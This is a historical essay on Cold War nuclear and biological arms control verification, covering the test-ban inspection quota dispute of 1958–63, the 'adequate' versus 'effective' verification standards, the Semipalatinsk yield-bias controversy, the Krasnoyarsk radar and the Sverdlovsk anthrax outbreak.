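On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. After seven months and many hurried tests, a moratorium took hold and lasted nearly three years, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and outlined an international control system for a permanent ban. The Eisenhower administration came to think this system would not adequately safeguard against small underground explosions, according to an American policy paper in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

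Scientists often could not tell explosions from shallow earthquakes using distant seismometers. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the first movement at each station should be away from the source. An earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. But if the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement. A very deep event must be natural, because nobody can drill that far, but depth was hard to measure.

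A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of February 1963, since published by the State Department, gave Air Force estimates of how well earthquakes in the Soviet Union could be told apart from nuclear tests. A system that could detect seismic events down to magnitude 4.0 would record about 170 shallow events there each year. Analysts could identify 20 of them as earthquakes from the first ground movement. Of the other 150, half would show signs of depth, though these would vary in reliability, and half would show no sign of a natural origin.

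The size of the bomb behind a signal was also uncertain. Magnitude 4.0 corresponded to about 1 kiloton in granite, 2 in tuff (a soft volcanic rock) and 11 to 22 in loose sediment. A tester could also weaken the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. The Joint Chiefs put the equivalent yield for a decoupled explosion at "perhaps 50–100 KT". Because of this uncertainty, inspecting the site was the obvious way to settle a doubtful case.

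### From twenty inspections to seven

According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year, and in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three in reply. The Americans later came down to 17 and then to 12. Time's *Russia* quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev as protesting, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." The Eisenhower administration insisted that the quota be based on scientific facts and detection capabilities, and rejected the Soviet proposal as a "purely political decision". The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and in November withdrew its acceptance of any inspections.

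Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation in Geneva, explained the rule behind the American figures to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York in November 1962. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, says that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Dean was willing to cap the count at 100, or 20 inspections. He added that new American research on detection would allow a figure nearer to eight or ten. Kuznetsov rejected any ratio, said that each country's own stations could identify every test, and offered two or three inspections.

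Dean also told Kuznetsov that three inspections a year would amount to one, because the United States could never risk using them all. Dresher's model of inspection quotas supports holding one back for a similar reason.

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy, accepting the principle of inspection and offering two or three inspections a year. He believed Dean had indicated that two to four would be enough. Kennedy's reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), said there had been a misunderstanding and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean denied ever suggesting three. If Khrushchev thought he was meeting an American offer, the reply may have looked to him like a retreat from it.

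Kennedy's letter also dealt with the fear of spying. He would accept reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey to the site, and he recognised that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence installation. But he would not confine inspections to earthquake zones, as Khrushchev wished, because an unexplained event outside those zones would be more suspicious than one inside them. Khrushchev answered on 7 January 1963 that inspection was "not necessary" and that he was offering it only for the sake of agreement.

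The United States reduced its demand to seven in February. Besides the remaining gap of four, the two sides disagreed about what an inspection was. Kuznetsov had offered "invitational" visits, whereas Dean wanted visits that the host could not refuse. Records of the Geneva conference published by the United Nations show that the American delegation still had to explain what it would count as one of its seven inspections. The American disarmament agency had in mind an area of 300 to 500 square kilometres for each.

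The negotiators also disagreed about what to settle first. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that he wanted to agree on the number of inspections before the procedures, while they wanted most of the procedures settled first. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces the letter. This was the quarrel of 1946 on a smaller scale. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one. Press reports, including Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the quota at 30 inspections, or slightly more than four a year, although the State Department said nobody had discussed a specific number with Khrushchev.

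### Who wanted a higher standard in Washington

American officials had disagreed for years about what the treaty required. Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, saw advantages in stopping tests. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought that testing kept the United States ahead, according to the National Security Archive.

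Under Kennedy, the disarmament agency's staff and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara were among those who argued for fewer inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) shows McNamara accepting a figure of about 60 suspicious events a year and judging that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. The Joint Chiefs counted 150 suspicious events, which would have meant 30 inspections under the one-in-five rule, and they had never approved fewer than 12 to 20.

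Both counts come from the same month and concern the same country. The disarmament agency thought that geography and other intelligence could shorten the list of suspicious events. The Joint Chiefs objected that this would help only on "the unrealistic assumption" that the Soviets were not trying to evade the ban. They argued that if the United States treated the Arctic as above suspicion because testing there was difficult, the Soviets would test there. The number of suspicious events therefore depended partly on what an official believed about Soviet intentions. The Joint Chiefs were right to allow for concealment, but secret tests at difficult sites would also require more time and money. By refusing to lower the count at all for such sites, the Joint Chiefs made it as high as possible.

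Agency statisticians tried to defend a small quota by calculating the chance that random inspections would expose a violation, but the results weakened their case. McNamara pointed out that an inspection would expose a test only if the instruments registered it, officials selected it from among the other events, the search area contained the site, and the inspectors found evidence there. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith multiplied these chances. Five inspections a year gave 1 chance in 100 of discovering a violation on fairly conservative assumptions, and six gave 3 in 100 on fairly liberal ones. Smith doubted that the American public would find either figure convincing.

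Invented numbers can illustrate what the four disputed inspections were worth. Suppose that six of 60 suspicious events are secret tests and that inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Suppose also that the search area contains the site half the time, and that inspectors in the right area find evidence half the time. Seven inspections would then have about a 16 per cent chance of exposing at least one of the six tests, and three inspections about a 7 per cent chance. If there were 150 suspicious events, the chance with seven inspections would also be only about 7 per cent. The dispute over how many events to count therefore mattered as much as the one over the quota.

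Deterring the opportunist in the earlier examples required a detection probability of 60 per cent, and neither quota comes near that. Good intelligence about where to look would raise the chance of detection, but the case for seven as a deterrent was not strong. Smith wrote that the main American objective had instead been to establish the "principle of inspection", and that a poor system would set a poor precedent. ADST (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy, also reports that the Western governments worried about the precedent for later agreements. Smith saw a problem with the argument that secret underground tests could not alter the military balance. If that was true, the treaty needed no inspections, and the Soviets were right that the demand for them was more political than technical.

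Others in Washington thought secret tests would matter a great deal. John McCone, the director of the CIA, believed that the Soviet Union could run a useful series of underground tests at scattered sites without risk of detection. In April the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that there was no reason to think the Soviets would not develop weapons secretly under the proposed treaty. *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1963), published by the State Department, opposed any ban that did not permit tests too small to detect. Besides fearing Soviet opportunism, the Chiefs argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could secure American superiority, an objection that no number of inspections could have met.

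In March, Representative Craig Hosmer wrote to Kennedy with seismic arguments against the American position. The disarmament agency published a rebuttal, which a delegate quoted in Geneva. The agency said that detection was frequently better beyond 620 miles than at 620 miles.

### Would better seismology have closed the gap?

In her history of these disputes, as Daley summarises it, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that technical evidence limits the range of plausible standards, because instruments have detection limits, evasion has costs and false alarms have measurable rates. Political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. The decoupling effect, for example, was real, but its practical importance depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed evasion would be easy and said that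 any remaining possibility of it disqualified a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what a cheat would risk.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, finds that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want an accord and think verification can work without too many drawbacks. She says talks fail because adversarial verification increases the pressure to cheat or spy, and because players who do not want an agreement make the real difficulties worse to block one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is worried about cheating or trying to obstruct an agreement. Gallagher (2002), in *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, observes that a state may demand intrusive inspection to gain high confidence in compliance or to make the negotiations fail. Critics of a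 ban made the reverse accusation. Cohen (1973), in *The Case Against Not Having a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, complained that American policymakers treated "adequacy" as negotiable and adjusted verification to suit the policy they wanted.

Some evidence indicates that seismology mattered more than Gallagher's account might suggest. The Western demand fell from about 20 inspections to seven as detection improved, and Dean cited the new research when he went below 12. The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections.

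The number of inspections the Soviets would accept, however, did not change in step with the science. It was three in August 1960, zero in November 1961 and two or three in December 1962. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most and probably none. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a telegram in which Thompson gave as one reason that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles." Better seismometers would not have reduced Khrushchev's interest in hiding the missiles.

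Perfect instruments would have ended the argument over the quota, because nobody would have needed inspectors. It is more doubtful that they would have produced a treaty. Real instruments cannot detect explosions below a certain size, and the Joint Chiefs reported a consensus that scientists could study most of the important principles of weapon design in explosions below 3 kilotons. As detection improved, the Chiefs would probably have shifted their objection to smaller tests. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test ban negotiations, similarly attributes the continued lack of a full ban mainly to the unwillingness of several American administrations to face whether to stop testing, not to any technical obstacle to adequate verification.

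Gallagher's explanation therefore fits the evidence fairly well, but it separates the technical range from the political choice more neatly than officials could in 1963. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about the range itself, partly because the Joint Chiefs refused to discount any event while the Soviets might be cheating.

### The treaty of 1963

When the American and British ambassadors delivered the Kennedy–Macmillan letter on 24 April, Khrushchev seemed to withdraw even his offer of two or three inspections. The American ambassador, Foy Kohler, reported in *Telegram 2727 from Moscow, April 25* that his British colleague wanted to delete a sentence saying that the Soviet government could agree only "on the basis of no inspections". Kohler left it in because the notes showed that Khrushchev had said it.

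In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which the Western governments had long favoured as an alternative. The three governments opened talks in Moscow on 15 July, agreed within 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and signed the treaty on 5 August. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

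The 1963 treaty has no clause on verification. Gallagher explains that each superpower's own monitoring systems would provide evidence of a test in any of the three forbidden environments. A government that feared an opportunist could accept this because it would have evidence of cheating, and one that feared spies could accept it because it kept foreign inspectors out. Both superpowers remained free to test underground, where they had not been able to agree on the number of inspections.

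## Soviet compliance disputes and the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification

The missiles and underground tests that the superpowers began to limit in the 1970s were harder to monitor from a distance than the explosions banned in 1963, so American officials had to say how much undetected cheating they would accept. They adopted a standard of "adequate" verification, the ability to detect significant violations in time to respond. After 1981 the Reagan administration adopted a stricter standard, "effective" verification, and accused the Soviet Union of breaking a series of agreements. Later evidence undermined one of its main accusations, about the size of Soviet nuclear tests, and confirmed another, about a radar in Siberia.

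### Two official definitions

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to *The politics of verification*, his administration and the next two considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for an effective response. In 1977 Congress wrote adequate verification into the law governing the disarmament agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

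Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, defended the standard by arguing that a cheater would face a "double bind", because any cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily. His argument relied on both sides having so many weapons that only a very large secret programme could change the balance, and a programme of that size would be hard to hide.

The "adequate" standard could allow a good deal of cheating. Under one proposal for ending the production of bomb material, monitoring would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of catching secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. A country that cheated could produce the equivalent of about 1 per cent of the stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown admitted that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page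 of the New York Times.

Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the disarmament agency, set out two new principles in 1981. The first was to decide which limits mattered strategically and then design the verification for them. Earlier negotiators had often chosen limits according to what they could verify. The SALT I agreement of 1972, for example, limited missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads, partly because of what the two sides could monitor (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Rostow's second principle was that verification should detect real threats in time and "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

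The second principle keeps the old standard and adds to it. According to Woolf, Reagan officials believed the Soviet Union had shown it might break rules even when this created no military risk, and they wanted to detect such breaches so they could respond politically. The two standards looked much alike, however, when these officials had to defend their own treaty. In the hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes this definition and a later one from Secretary of State James Baker, who in 1992 added "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to what verification should detect.

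The definitions therefore differed mainly over small breaches. Whether these are worth detecting depends on why one believes a state commits them. If they come from sloppiness, finding every one is hardly worth the expense, but if a rival uses them to test how much it can get away with, each one matters.

Supporters of the "adequate" standard did not claim to trust Moscow. *SALT II*, a defence of the 1979 treaty from the ratification debate, gives as its first principle that "we do not trust the Soviets". Under the disarmament agency's guidance, the necessary level of verification depended on how friendly or hostile the states were, as well as on the risk from violations, the ease of responding and the political benefits of the treaty. An official who thought the Soviet Union had become more hostile could therefore find a treaty inadequate under the same standard.

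Some critics went further than Rostow. *The politics of verification* describes a "metaphysical" school that presumed the Soviets were cheating and wanted proof that they were not. Its best-known maxim was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no inspection result could count against it. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband said he had been adequately faithful to her.

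### Better instruments and more doubt

Rostow's wish to limit ambiguity can conflict with good verification. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) models a game in which one state decides whether to cheat and an observing state decides whether to accuse it. In his numerical example, the observer has an instrument that signals guilt or innocence. With a poor instrument, the first state cheats 53 per cent of the time, and a guilty signal leads the observer to put the chance of a violation at 63 per cent. With a better instrument, the first state cheats only 12 per cent of the time, but a guilty signal leads the observer to put the chance at 50 per cent, the point of greatest uncertainty.

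The better instrument's signal is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of a violation by about 7.6, against 1.5 for the poor instrument. But the observer starts with a much lower suspicion, because the other state knows about the instrument and rarely risks cheating. If the observer ignored this and kept its original suspicion of 53 per cent, the same signal would raise it to about 90 per cent. A government that doubts whether its rival fears detection will therefore find the signals from better instruments reassuringly clear. If its doubt is mistaken, it will be too confident in its accusations.

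O'Neill also sorted twelve accusations that the Reagan administration published in 1987, comparing them with replies from the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms agreements. In six cases, including the size of Soviet nuclear tests and the charges about biological and chemical weapons, the administration and the association disagreed mainly about the facts. They agreed that the Siberian radar broke a treaty.

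### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. To check compliance from a distance, American scientists estimated the yield of each Soviet test from its seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of the waves that reach distant instruments. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

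Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that scientists find from explosions of known yield. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock, which absorbs less of the waves' energy than the hot rock deep under Nevada. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk, so *a* has to be larger there. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the bias.

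The same seismic record could indicate a gross violation or none, depending on the correction for bias. In an example with invented numbers, *a* is 4.0 and *b* is 0.8 for Nevada, and the true bias is 0.35. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the limit, would have a magnitude of 6.09. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correction would estimate about 410 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 would lower the estimate to about 230 kilotons, still far above the limit, and the full correction would lower it to 150.

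Even with the right correction, estimates vary. O'Neill notes that a 150-kiloton explosion might by chance produce an estimate of 200. Such random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, but an error in the correction pushes every estimate in the same direction. Twenty tests that all seem too large may then be no better evidence of cheating than one, although an official who already suspects cheating could easily see a pattern in them.

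David Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, when American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA thought it had not. The disarmament agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had. Hafemeister says the disagreement was essentially about the bias, and that the government's figure for it was much too low. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believes that politics influenced the process, because the charge relieved pressure on Washington to accept the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He was a participant with strong views, but the later reversal supports his claim that the figure was too low.

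The treaty provided for an exchange of geological and seismic data that would have helped to settle the correction. SIPRI's *Verification* explains that the exchange could not begin until the United States ratified the treaty, which it had not done. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987) reports that the Reagan administration had judged the treaty's verification ineffective. That judgment therefore helped to delay the data exchange, which might have eased the administration's doubts.

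In July 1986 a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began setting up seismic instruments near the Soviet test site. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes this as a breach in Soviet military secrecy that a private group achieved before the American government did. To satisfy the Soviet military, however, the scientists had agreed to switch off the instruments if testing resumed, so they could not use them to measure the explosions in dispute.

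In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries directly measured two nuclear tests, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses recorded how quickly it shortened. Because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, this gave the yield without any assumption about how seismic waves travel to distant stations. Scientists could then check the bias by comparing the measured yield with the seismic magnitude of the same test.

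The result favoured a larger correction. Hafemeister credits two geophysicists, Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, with proposing the higher figure before the experiment. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the charge. The better correction had removed the main evidence of a violation, although one measured explosion at Semipalatinsk could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had stayed within the limit.

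### What satellites could show at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences and allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only near its borders and facing outwards. A large inland radar covering a country's own territory could help guide interceptors to incoming warheads. Such radars take years to build, so the rule was also meant to give early notice if either side was preparing a nationwide defence.

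In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to Dewey, it was 465 miles from the nearest border, Mongolia's, and faced inwards across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory. American intelligence had missed it for about 18 months because nobody was looking there. The legal question was fairly simple once analysts had the photographs, which showed where the radar was and which way it faced.

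The Soviet government said that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The Reagan administration found a violation, as did several prominent supporters of arms control. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation at SALT I, and former Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara were among four authors who called the radar a violation in 1984. They did so before the administration's compliance report of February 1985, according to *Radar Violation*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times.

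Soviet officials privately knew the accusation was correct. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence matters for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. The National Security Archive has published his note.

### A clear breach with a disputed purpose

The radar's military significance was much less clear than its illegality. Richard Perle, the Assistant Secretary of Defense, said that radars of this kind "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA officer responsible for estimates of Soviet strategic weapons, thought it could provide early warning but could also supply data for missile defence. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported both views. If an attacker could easily destroy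 the radar, it would be a weak basis for a national defence.

In 1988 twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the radar was near important missile bases, that it was exceptionally powerful, and that its location reduced warning time by at least six minutes. They inferred that the Soviet Union meant it for "battle management", the direction of interceptors during an attack. An internal CIA report of June 1986 had already offered a more mundane explanation. As Hoffman describes it, the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network, and the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The CIA did not declassify the report until 2000, so it did not inform the public debate.

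The senators reasonably assumed that a military planner would give up six minutes of warning only for a military reason, but a government short of money may accept a worse site to avoid building on a remote one. Hafemeister, writing after the Cold War, called the radar a clear-cut violation but thought it was not militarily significant as an aid to shooting down American missiles.

The administration also debated whether to declare a "material breach", legally a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend the treaty. Powell sent Reagan a paper on the question in July 1988 (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*). Most officials thought the radar qualified because it had already eroded the warning time that the treaty was meant to provide. Yet no agency proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and nobody had a specific military response in mind. Supporters and opponents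 of a declaration both relied on the deterrence model. Supporters said that silence would send Moscow the wrong signal about compliance, and opponents replied that a declaration with no action behind it could signal weakness.

### From the visit to the admission

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took American members of Congress, a scientist and some journalists to the site. According to Hoffman, they took more than 1,000 photographs and nobody tried to stop them. The visit was unusually open, but the location was still illegal. In October Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept only dismantling.

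The Soviet leadership still hoped to get something in return. A memorandum of 21 November 1987, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, suggested trading the radar for concessions over American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Soviets argued that these were new installations outside American territory, while Washington called them modernised versions of existing ones. As a last resort, the memorandum proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

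In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar but still insisted that it was for tracking "space objects", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A Soviet negotiator later suggested that the two countries run it together, and said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. According to the State Department, the American delegate rejected joint operation as a remedy for the violation. At the treaty review in August, Washington said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood.

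The Soviet Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally admitted to Baker in September 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning and had been built where it was for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). In October he told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an "open violation" of the ABM Treaty, and said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this explanation because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. The admission may also be evidence that Soviet aims had changed under Gorbachev.

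Reagan officials were right that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty and that the Soviet explanation was false, but those who saw it as the start of a nationwide defence were probably wrong. The CIA had reached much the same conclusion as Shevardnadze three years before he did, so the evidence that the Soviets chose the site to save money does not depend only on his word.

### Doctrine or belief about Moscow

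Allan Krass, who wrote the SIPRI study of verification, argued that disputes about verification often stand in for disputes about military doctrine and the worth of arms control. People who think a few extra missiles make no political difference can tolerate small undetected breaches, but people who think even a slight lead helps a state coerce its rivals cannot. Krass connected "adequate" verification with the first doctrine and "effective" verification with the second. He pointed out that three administrations had reported excellent compliance with SALT and that the Reagan administration had rejected SALT on the same evidence.

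The timing partly supports Krass. Rostow announced the new standard two years before satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, so the discovery cannot explain the change. The accusations also helped people with other aims. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* recalls that Krasnoyarsk strengthened the case for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that the ABM Treaty constrained. But Krass overstated his case when he said the evidence had stayed the same. By 1985, when he wrote, it included the radar, which Smith and McNamara also considered illegal.

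The positions people took are also evidence against a strong version of the surrogate argument. The Department of Energy ran the American nuclear test programme and had much to lose from a complete ban, yet it did not consider it likely that the Soviets had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Arms control advocates agreed that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, although they had reason to protect the treaty from its critics. Doctrine probably had more influence on the yield dispute, where the answer depended on a disputed correction, than on the radar question, which a photograph could largely settle.

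Doctrine is harder to separate from belief about Moscow, because the two tend to go together. People who value a small military lead will often expect the Soviet Union to seek one. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian warheads, offers a partial test. Woolf quotes Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld as saying that the government "saw no need to include detailed verification measures" because neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. A more favourable view of Russian intentions may have been enough to remove the demand for strict verification. But Rumsfeld also said that the United States no longer based the size of its forces on the Russian threat, so a violation would also have mattered less.

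On balance, beliefs about Soviet intent explain why the Reagan standard also covered small breaches better than they explain all the opposition to arms control. An official who believed Soviet leaders were testing American resolve had reason to care about a minor violation, regardless of the value of a few extra missiles. Officials who wanted freedom to test weapons or build missile defences had a separate reason to reject a treaty, as the Joint Chiefs had in 1963.

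### Whether small breaches invite larger ones

American hawks rejected the claim that minor violations did not matter. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that such violations showed how the Soviet Union approached agreements, and that Moscow would take advantage of any relaxation in American surveillance. On this view, a government should insist on strict compliance over small matters so that its rival believes it will do so over large ones.

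The early disputes were modest. In 1973 American surveillance found about 150 new Soviet silos that looked much like missile silos. By 1977 Washington had accepted that the Soviets were using them as launch control centres. In 1976 the Soviets were late dismantling 41 old launchers, but they reported the delay before the Americans raised it. Heritage was suspicious of the procedural lapses that followed, though disorganisation could as easily have caused them.

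Dewey made a stronger case in 1987, arguing that the 1970s standard rested on the mistaken assumption that the possibility of detection alone would deter violations, when Moscow had faced almost no political or military consequences for them. Woolf records a similar view among analysts who opposed treaties in those years because they expected the United States to detect violations and do nothing, a problem Iklé had raised in 1961.

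The radar is the hawks' best evidence. It stood ten storeys high, so its builders must have expected satellites to find it eventually. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, American analysts concluded that the Soviets had planned it at the height of détente, the period of better relations in the 1970s. If the aim was to save money, the gain was too small to justify risking a strong response. The builders therefore either expected Washington to do very little or hardly considered the treaty at all.

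The innocent explanation of the radar's purpose therefore doesn't excuse the violation, because a state that breaks an agreement to save on construction costs acts opportunistically even if it has no plan to build a nationwide defence. But this doesn't show that tolerating small breaches leads to larger ones. Neither Katayev's note nor the 1987 memorandum connects the radar with American leniency over silos or launchers, and no nationwide missile defence followed.

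Krass warned that using verification to demonstrate resolve would eventually destroy verification. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, though, firmness seems to have helped. The United States made dismantling the radar a condition of further nuclear agreements, and Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty enough to accept. A Soviet government that did not want such a treaty would have had less reason to agree.

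In November 1989, *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989) took the admission as a reason to press Moscow for another confession, about its own work on strategic defences.

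## Sverdlovsk and yellow rain: two accusations against the Soviet Union

In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the bans on biological and toxin weapons in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and in Laos, in both cases on incomplete evidence. Satellites could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but they could not show how people in Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax or what had fallen on villages in Laos. Later research confirmed the central claim about Sverdlovsk and discredited most of the evidence from Laos.

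The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Its negotiators created no inspectorate and gave no party the right to visit another's laboratories. A government that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When Washington asked about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Soviet officials answered that it was an internal public health matter and that they had no duty to consult.

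### Tainted meat or a military laboratory

Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, rarely, breathing in bacterial spores. In April and May 1979 it killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, some putting the death toll at about a thousand. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts then looked more carefully at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, and found possible corroboration. They had held this material for months without a reason to check it for signs of an accident.

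By March 1980 an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological weapons programme at a military facility in Sverdlovsk. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980) includes a dissent by the department's own analysts, who agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of biological weapons but did not think it was adequate evidence of current production.

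In articles published in 1980, Soviet officials described an anthrax outbreak among livestock south of the city and said that people had caught the disease by eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals. This explanation was reasonable on its face, because the region had had anthrax since before the 1917 revolution and farm animals did die of it that spring. Local health workers also acted as if they believed it. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, one of them and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat, while KGB agents took the medical records from his office.

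Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, doubted that anyone outside the Soviet Union had enough evidence to decide. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that the CIA brought him in to help assess the outbreak. Soviet officials at first turned down his requests to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986 he tried again through Martin Kaplan, who ran the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs. This approach, described in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), led to an invitation to Moscow, where he met four physicians who had dealt with the epidemic.

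Two of the physicians came to the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases, 79 from eating meat and 17 from skin contact, with 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recall that those of them who attended the meetings found the account plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of cases. Other critics of the American charge were less careful. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for the charge "largely discredited".

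In the CIA's *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988), American intelligence officials agreed with Meselson that the Soviet account was "plausible" but objected that it did not fit their other intelligence, which pointed to an airborne accident. They also noted that the account had changed, as earlier versions had mentioned few or no deaths. The change was a fair reason for suspicion, although a government embarrassed by a failure of meat inspection might also have played down the deaths.

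### Yeltsin's statement and the 1994 study

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the chief Communist Party official of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying, without giving details, that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". The chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament later said he doubted that the infection had come from the military facility, and officials there said they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape. Yeltsin's statement was more credible because it reflected badly on his own time in office, but it also discredited the regime he had helped to bring down, so a sceptic could still ask for proof.

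Meselson left for Russia a few days later, according to Brickley's *Matthew Meselson*. His team worked in the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the researchers had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate the families. They copied names and dates from gravestones in the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims. Local pathologists had notes on 42 autopsies, which indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, asking where each person had lived, worked and spent the first days of April.

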